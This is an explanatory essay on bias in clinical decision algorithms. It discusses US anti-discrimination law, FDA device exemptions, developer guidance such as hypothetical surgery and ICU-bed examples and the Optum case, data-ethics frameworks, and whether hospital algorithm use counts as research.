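The 2024 rule is still largely in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The official notice of that judgment in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision support tools among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the other provisions remain in force. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination by race, national origin, age and disability, and the remaining protections on sex.

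However, HHS has narrowed what it treats as racial discrimination. For race, Section 1557 relies on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers all federally funded programmes. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI prohibited intentional discrimination and also practices with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations in December 2025. HHS did the same on 23 July 2026, with immediate effect.

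HHS argues that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the effects test encouraged hospitals and others to make decisions by race to avoid trouble with regulators. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intent to discriminate. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, HHS also deleted a provision that had allowed funded organisations to give special consideration to race when a group was inadequately served.

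It is uncertain whether this change also applies to Section 1557. The 2024 rule requires hospitals to obey the specific prohibitions in the department's Title VI regulations, which no longer cover discriminatory effects. But under the rule, these prohibitions do not limit its general ban on discrimination, and LeadingAge describes the July change as limited to Title VI. Federal enforcement against unintentional racial effects has ended under Title VI and has probably ended under Section 1557 too. Title VI does not cover sex, so the change does not directly affect a woman's claim that the software favours men.

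Individual patients lost little in July 2026, because the Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. That left such claims to the government, according to the National Law Review. The 2024 rule adopts the enforcement mechanisms of the older civil rights statutes, which suggests that the same limit applies to racial claims under Section 1557 but does not settle the matter. Patients can still sue over intentional discrimination. They can also complain to the civil rights office, which can seek a voluntary settlement and, if that fails, start proceedings to cut off a hospital's federal funding.

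The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, objected to the Justice Department's rule, arguing that the old regulations had let communities challenge reduced access to care and harmful delays without having to prove explicit intent. The bed example supports this objection. Before the change, the government could have acted on a comparison showing that the survival ranking excluded group B and saved fewer people than a fairer rule. Now that comparison is at most evidence of the hospital's motives. A hospital that bought the software in good faith would probably face no federal penalty for its racial effect. The case for intent would be stronger if managers learned of the effect and kept the software, but they could know about the harm without intending it. State law, which the 2024 rule leaves in place, may protect some patients better.

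### Software that escapes device regulation

Discrimination law usually takes effect after a hospital has started using an algorithm, but medical-device law, the main subject of Evans and Ossorio's article, can require a review before anyone sells it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Software companies feared that the agency was about to regulate stand-alone medical programs broadly, and they pressed Congress to clarify the law. In response, Congress included a section in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 that removes five categories of software from the legal definition of a device. Four cover things like billing, wellness apps, health records and data transfer. The fifth covers some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.

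Decision support software that analyses medical images or certain diagnostic signals remains a regulated device. Other decision support software is exempt if its maker intends it to let professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The exemption depends on what the maker intends, so software can qualify even if it fails to explain itself. To judge intention, the FDA can consider labels, advertisements and other statements, as well as evidence that the maker knows customers use the product in some other way. Evans and Ossorio argue that in practice the maker's statements usually decide the matter, and that the FDA has had little success in using known misuse to prove a different intention. If the vendor of an intensive-care model stated on the label that doctors must verify every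 recommendation, the model would therefore probably escape FDA review, even if the vendor knew that doctors simply followed it.

Evans and Ossorio think the FDA has one way to rebut such a claim, by showing that nobody could use the product as its maker says. By that reasoning, the FDA could refuse the exemption to software so opaque that the doctors it is meant for are unlikely to understand its advice. Evans and Ossorio imagine a model that predicts cancer patients with green cars will outlive those with red ones. Its predictions might be accurate, but a doctor would have no medical reason to accept or reject them.

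To use this argument, the FDA needs a standard for what doctors can understand. Evans and Ossorio suggest that experts could draw up a list of features, such as a maximum number of variables or a plausible causal mechanism, or that developers could show their software's output to a panel of doctors and ask whether it made sense to them. The FDA's draft guidance of December 2017 adopted neither approach and did not discuss machine learning.

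Their legal argument is convincing, but such a standard would not reliably catch bias. The survival-ranking software in the bed example could easily meet it. The software could show a doctor that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving in intensive care and list the age, blood pressure and test results behind that figure. The doctor could check each item and find nothing wrong, but would not learn from the explanation that the patient stands to gain three times as much from the bed as the person ranked higher, or that nobody in group B is being admitted.

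Access to the underlying data would be more useful for that purpose. According to the draft guidance, professionals cannot independently evaluate a recommendation based on non-public information. Evans and Ossorio conclude that software that mines secret, proprietary datasets does not qualify for the exemption. They add that US privacy law allows doctors who use the software to treat patients to inspect the records behind it. They also want the FDA to withhold the exemption from vendors whose contracts forbid customers from discussing faults, because exempt software is not covered by the agency's usual system for reporting harm. These measures would make it easier to check for differences between groups but would not require anyone to do so.

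### Whether doctors can correct the software

Congress exempted software that doctors can check, treating a doctor's power to override it as a safeguard. Evans and Ossorio suspect that most patients would want their doctor to have that power, but they don't assume that using it always helps. A doctor who overrides the software may know something it was not programmed to consider, but may also be ignoring sound evidence or relying on established knowledge that is itself biased. Another reason they mention for keeping doctors involved is that a doctor must act in the patient's best interest, while the software's default settings may reflect the institution's finances or its goals for the whole patient population.

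Letting doctors override the ranking is a poor way to correct a bias between groups. Doctors see patients one at a time, and in the bed example every individual prediction is correct, so the pattern appears only when someone adds up the admissions. A doctor who overrides the ranking to admit Mary also takes the bed from Sue, whose doctor may object just as strongly. Hospital managers are better placed to notice the pattern and change the ranking.

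The exemption can also leave doctors liable for the software's mistakes. If the label calls for independent review, a doctor who relies mainly on the software is using it "off-label", or in a way the label does not cover. That is legal, and the FDA cannot stop it, but Evans and Ossorio warn that the doctor, not the manufacturer, is then generally liable for any injury. The doctor may be liable even though no regulator has reviewed the software and nobody can explain its reasoning.

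### The cost of stricter rules

Evans and Ossorio see problems with having the FDA review everything. If it treated all but the simplest programs as impossible to explain, software that merely applies published guidelines and drug labels would reach hospitals quickly, while software that learns from patients' actual outcomes could wait for years. They regard that delay as a loss because established medical knowledge has its own faults. Clinical trials may not reflect the patients doctors see, journals favour studies in which the treatment worked, and commercial interests sometimes shape guidelines. Companies would also have little reason to make complex software easier to explain if the FDA would regulate it regardless.

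Review before sale has limits too. They argue that for software that combines thousands of facts about each patient, the right answer may be unknowable until hospitals use the software and follow what happens. This is a reasonable argument for studying software after its release, but it is weaker for software that rations care, because its predictions of death can help cause those deaths.

The FDA replaced its draft with final guidance in 2022, then revised it in January 2026 to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. This should reduce some of the delay that Evans and Ossorio feared. It would help little with software that must choose between Mary and Sue, because intensive care may be clinically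 appropriate for both.

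## Remedies: from choosing the data to monitoring in the hospital

The law leaves most of the work of preventing bias to the people who build and use clinical algorithms. Ossorio helped write a guide for them, *Do no harm* (Wiens, Saria, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2019), which sets out the steps from choosing a problem to selling a finished product. She was the only one of its 13 authors based at a law school. In the article's main example of bias, an algorithm that predicts whether someone should have surgery may favour people who can reach and afford the operation. The article gives this example only one sentence, so the figures below are hypothetical.

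### A model that recommends surgery

A hospital has records of 1,000 insured and 1,000 uninsured patients. In each group, 500 would benefit from an operation, and symptoms and test results show which 500. Only patients who would benefit have the operation, but many of them, especially the uninsured, go without it because of its cost. A developer trains a model to predict who had surgery, with insurance status as one input. The software recommends surgery when the predicted probability is above 50%.

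| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Would benefit | 500 | 500 |
| Had the operation | 400 | 150 |
| Predicted probability for those who would benefit | 80% | 30% |
| Recommended for surgery | 500 | 0 |

The model turns unequal access into complete exclusion, because 30% is below the cutoff. It still looks accurate, because its recommendations match the records for 1,750 of the 2,000 patients, or 87.5%. A perfect model would recommend surgery to all 1,000 patients who would benefit, but it would match the records for only 1,550 patients, or 77.5%, so a developer who compared the two models on accuracy would choose the biased one.

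### Before training

Wiens and colleagues start with the choice of problem, because many researchers work on whatever question already has labelled data. One popular exercise is predicting deaths in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, where models have reached an AUC of about 0.9. But a model may reach that score by detecting end-of-life care, in which case doctors already know what it predicts.

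Their next advice is to ask how, when and why someone collected the data. Staff enter diagnosis codes after a visit, mainly for billing, and the codes may match the real diagnosis poorly. Developers should therefore not use them as the truth a model learns to predict, though the codes can serve as inputs if they exist when the model makes its prediction. Asking about the data's origins addresses skewed records and badly chosen targets. In the surgery case, it would reveal that the records show who received an operation, not who needed one, but it would not supply a better target. A surgeon's opinion that a patient is suitable comes closer to need, but patients get that opinion only after a referral, and some uninsured patients never see a doctor who could refer them.

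Developers should also check that the training data represent the setting where a hospital will use the model and include enough data on each population it is meant to serve. This addresses underrepresentation and some failures in new settings. It would not reveal the fault in the surgery model, because uninsured patients already make up half of the records. More records with the same history would only make the model's 30% estimate more precise.

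Wiens and colleagues want ethicists, social scientists and regulatory scholars to join the project before bias gets into the model. They may be the most likely to ask who could not afford the operation, and to notice proxies. Deleting insurance status would help in this example: the predicted probability would become 55% for every patient who would benefit (550 operations among 1,000 people), and the software would recommend surgery for all of them. But a postcode or a count of past visits could reveal who is insured and undo this improvement. The remedy is weak because it depends on what the team happens to think of. Wiens and colleagues say that developers can correct some bias during training, but they offer no test of when developers have corrected enough and give ethicists no power to stop a project.

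They also ask whether researchers may infer a patient's smoking habits or HIV status when the patient has declined to disclose them. The same question arises when a developer wants to check for bias by comparing results by race, but has no record of patients' race and could infer it from other data.

### Testing the model and reporting its failures

A test is misleading if information about the answer leaks into it. Chest X-ray collections often hold several images of one patient, so developers must put all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data. Leakage can also come from the setting. If most of the sick people in a speech study were recorded at one site, a model may learn to associate that site's background noise with illness.

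Expert review can catch errors that don't show up in a model's score. In one study, doctors reviewed the drugs that a model associated with a high risk of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, and found oral vancomycin, which treats it. The model was partly detecting that doctors already suspected the infection. The researchers fixed this by training only on data up to two days before the diagnosis. A doctor who saw insurance status among the reasons for a surgery recommendation would probably object, but might not question "four previous visits".

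Wiens and colleagues also tell developers to report where a model is likely to fail. They give the example of sepsis models built on data from adults, which are unlikely to suit children. A patient's language can also affect a model's accuracy. A Kaiser Health News article in the Los Angeles Times (2020) describes Canadian software that estimated the risk of Alzheimer's disease from speech and was more accurate for some patients than for others. Frank Rudzicz, one of the researchers, explained that people may struggle to find a word because they are unfamiliar with English.

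Reporting results by group is the step most likely to expose the surgery model's bias. Of the patients who had the operation, the model recommends surgery for all 400 who were insured and none of the 150 who were not. But it would pass a calibration check in each group, because its predictions of 80% for insured patients and 30% for uninsured patients match the shares of suitable patients who had surgery. Wiens and colleagues do not specifically ask for results by race or income, so a developer could follow their advice and still omit the comparison.

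They do recommend measures closer to what happens to patients. One is the number needed to benefit:

patients flagged per true case × true cases treated per patient who benefits

If a model flags five people for every true case it finds, and doctors must treat four true cases for one patient to benefit, staff have to act on 20 flags to help one person. Calculating this number separately for each group could show that a model helps one group much less than another for the same effort.

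### Silent mode, clinical studies and monitoring

Before doctors act on a model, Wiens and colleagues want the hospital to run it in silent mode, where clinical experts can see its live predictions but nobody follows them. This tests the model on the hospital's own current patients, so it is a good way to catch failures in a new setting. It is less likely to catch bias that doctors are used to. Experts who review patients one at a time may not see a low score as an error if the patient was unlikely to get the operation anyway. They would need to see all the recommendations sorted by insurance status to notice that none were for uninsured patients.

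A clinical study then tests whether using the model improves care, since accurate predictions do not guarantee that it will. DeepMind's tool for predicting acute kidney failure could warn doctors up to 48 hours ahead, but it gave two false alarms for every correct one, and patients' kidney function did not improve, according to the Los Angeles Times. Randomised trials are often the cleanest method, but Wiens and colleagues point out that staff may be confused if they must follow one routine for patients in the treatment group and another for everyone else. They suggest alternatives such as a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards adopt the model in turn and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

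A trial can address any of the routes to bias if it measures the right outcomes in the right patients. If researchers recorded only how well patients recovered from surgery, the biased model would do well, because everyone it selected was suitable. They would see the harm only if they also followed the uninsured patients it did not select. An average result could also hide harm to a small group.

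Monitoring should continue after the trial, because populations and clinical practice change. Regular checks could have caught the sepsis model that began raising false alarms when hospitals ordered more lactate tests. But a biased model can appear to improve under monitoring if its recommendations shape the records used to check it. If the hospital acts on every recommendation of the surgery model, next year's records will show operations for 500 insured patients and no uninsured ones. The model's agreement with the records will rise from 87.5% to 100%, while the gap in access will be at its widest. To detect the gap, the hospital must compare the people who get surgery with the people who need it, which requires a measure of need that does not come from the model or from past operations.

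### What the advice would have caught in the Optum algorithm

The Optum algorithm, which used future cost as a proxy for patients' need for extra help, is a real case for testing this advice. Obermeyer's unusual dataset made it possible to study how the algorithm was built as well as the scores it gave. He calls the choice of cost a "problem formulation error", in which a convenient label produces bias on a large scale.

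Asking why the data existed would probably have prevented the error, because cost records, like diagnosis codes, exist to document payment. The later steps would have been less reliable. Including more Black patients in the training data would not have changed what the health system spent on them, and testing in silent mode or monitoring would have shown that the cost predictions were accurate. To find the error, someone had to compare the scores with a separate measure of health.

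The rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of flagged patients also shows how much can depend on the target. In a programme with 1,000 places, Black patients would get 465 places instead of 177, leaving 288 fewer for everyone else. A hospital that corrects the prediction must therefore still decide whether to enlarge the programme.

The 46.5% figure is calculated as if the bias were gone, so it is better evidence of the size of the problem than of the success of any repair. A repaired model could still make errors. If developers replaced cost with the number of illnesses on a patient's record, people who rarely see a doctor would look healthier than they are. Later changes in how doctors record illness could also shift the scores, so the repaired model would need the same monitoring as the original.

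### What companies should do

Developers can follow such advice only if their employers give them the time and data access it requires. *Ethical Responsibilities for Companies That Process Personal Data* (McCoy, Allen and colleagues, 2023), which Ossorio wrote with seven co-authors, proposes standards for these employers and any other company that handles personal data. The standards, called the Ethical Data Practices framework, cover data from outside medicine because companies can infer a person's illnesses from other records.

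McCoy and colleagues define discrimination as wrongly disadvantaging people based on their actual or inferred membership in a salient social group. "Inferred" matters because software can assign people to a group without asking them. But several of their examples fit the definition only loosely. For example, some online shops showed higher prices to customers in poor areas because those areas had fewer competing shops. This looks more like a disparate impact than a decision about a group.

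Their principle of fairly distributing benefits and burdens covers such cases better. It requires companies to avoid burdening some groups disproportionately and to promote fair access to the benefits. The surgery model would violate both requirements, because it was built partly from the records of uninsured patients, whom it then excludes.

The framework also has principles of minimising harm, respecting autonomy, transparency, accountability and inclusion. Autonomy has limits in it: people should not be free to consent to uses of their data that discriminate against others. One person's data can support inferences about everyone in the same group, so individual consent cannot make a biased use fair. McCoy and colleagues translate the principles into five practical demands:

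- collect and keep only the data that a service needs or that its users would reasonably expect it to use;
- offer people fewer but more meaningful choices, and stop sharing their data for purposes of little social value;
- publish short statements that users can understand and full policies that regulators can check;
- assess the social impact of data practices before launch and at intervals afterwards;
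- involve the people affected, for instance through committees that review requests for patient data.

Impact assessments are the part of the framework that most directly addresses bias. Before a launch, developers would have to say whether they had studied possible sources of bias in their data. Later, the company would look for and correct practices that exclude or exploit disadvantaged groups. This may conflict with the demand to collect little data, because a company that holds no information on race cannot easily compare results by race. The framework has no specific rule for that conflict.

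McCoy and colleagues expect some companies to comply voluntarily, to protect their reputation or to prepare for stricter laws. But they conclude that self-regulation is not enough on its own and that consistent compliance will require government action. They suggest that in the meantime hospitals can refuse to share data with developers who do not meet the standards. The consulting firm Deloitte supported the project with a gift to the University of Pennsylvania, and Ossorio disclosed bioethics consulting for the drug companies Eli Lilly and Roche-Genentech.

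The main objection in the published replies is that voluntary compliance has already been tried and has not worked. Spector-Bagdady and Price (2023), in *Translating Commercial Health Data Privacy Ethics into Change*, argue that protecting privacy rarely wins customers, who seldom read policies and who give up their data for convenience. They also doubt that fear of regulation changes what companies do. Their example is Google, which had public principles against unfair bias but dismissed the two leaders of its ethical AI team. One of them, Timnit Gebru, linked her dismissal to concerns she had raised about biased data. Their evidence is mostly about privacy, but the argument is probably stronger for bias, since customers can rarely see that an algorithm has treated their group worse.

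Spector-Bagdady and Price also summarise other commentaries. Fowler and colleagues say that government action is most warranted where the public cannot protect itself. Parasidis describes obstacles to passing a law, including disputes over whether individuals could sue and whether federal rules would override stronger state ones. Deeney and Kostick-Quenet think that existing computational tools could audit what companies do with data. A separate commentary, *No Means No* (2023), proposes respect for dignity as a fourth substantive principle. McCoy and colleagues had discussed respect for dignity as part of autonomy.

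### Research or hospital operations

In the Kaiser Health News article, Ossorio said that medical AI needs careful oversight because it is so new and many of its risks are unknown. She was more specific in July 2020, in *An invisible hand* (Robbins and Brodwin, 2020). That article, published by the health news site STAT, reported that many hospitals were using algorithms to guide care without telling patients.

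Hospitals justified this by saying that the algorithms were part of their operations, not research. US rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Research on human subjects generally needs approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that weighs the risks to participants. It generally also needs the participants' informed consent, unless the board waives it. A hospital that runs the same algorithm on the same patients to improve its own services can call that operations and do without the approval and the consent.

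UCLA Health took this view of a model that predicted which patients would need hospital care, and Oregon Health and Science University took the same view of a sepsis algorithm. By contrast, doctors at Parkland Hospital in Dallas asked patients for consent to use a tool that predicted whether they would die within 48 hours.

Ossorio told STAT that no clear line separates research from quality control and operations, and that experts disagree about where to draw it. She acknowledged that hospitals have good reasons to collect data for quality control, and that asking for consent every time could burden and confuse patients. But she thought people put too much into the "operations bucket". She advised applying to the review board and then either getting consent or justifying a waiver.

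What counts as research also affects whether anyone outside the hospital learns of a bias. Some hospitals told STAT that they did not share data on how well their algorithms worked because they were not doing research. Oregon reported that its sepsis algorithm had assessed 18,000 patients and flagged 1,659, that nurses were concerned about 210 of those flagged, and that the algorithm's effect on deaths and length of stay was inconclusive. Those totals don't show whether it missed more sepsis in one racial group than in another. The rules may also discourage careful testing, since a hospital that plans a trial and publishes the results has to go through ethics review, while one that just switches the software on may not.

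Doctors told STAT that they did not tell patients about the algorithms because they made the final decision themselves and because explaining an algorithm would take time from more useful conversations. Three of the four seriously ill patients whom STAT asked did not want to be told. But *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites larger recent surveys in which 63% of US adults said it was very true that they would want to be notified. The paper applies the legal test for informed consent, which is whether the information would matter to a reasonable patient's decision.

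Telling patients would respect that wish, but it would do little to reveal bias, because one patient cannot see how an algorithm treats a whole group. A review board could ask for results by group before approving a tool, but it might not. Spector-Bagdady and Price cite the legal scholar Carl Schneider's view that the board system is unaccountable and inconsistent. Ossorio called for more than board approval, telling STAT that hospitals should study a tool before they rely on it for decisions about care. She also questioned the assurance that doctors always have the final say, asking what would happen if they relied on the algorithm above all other information.
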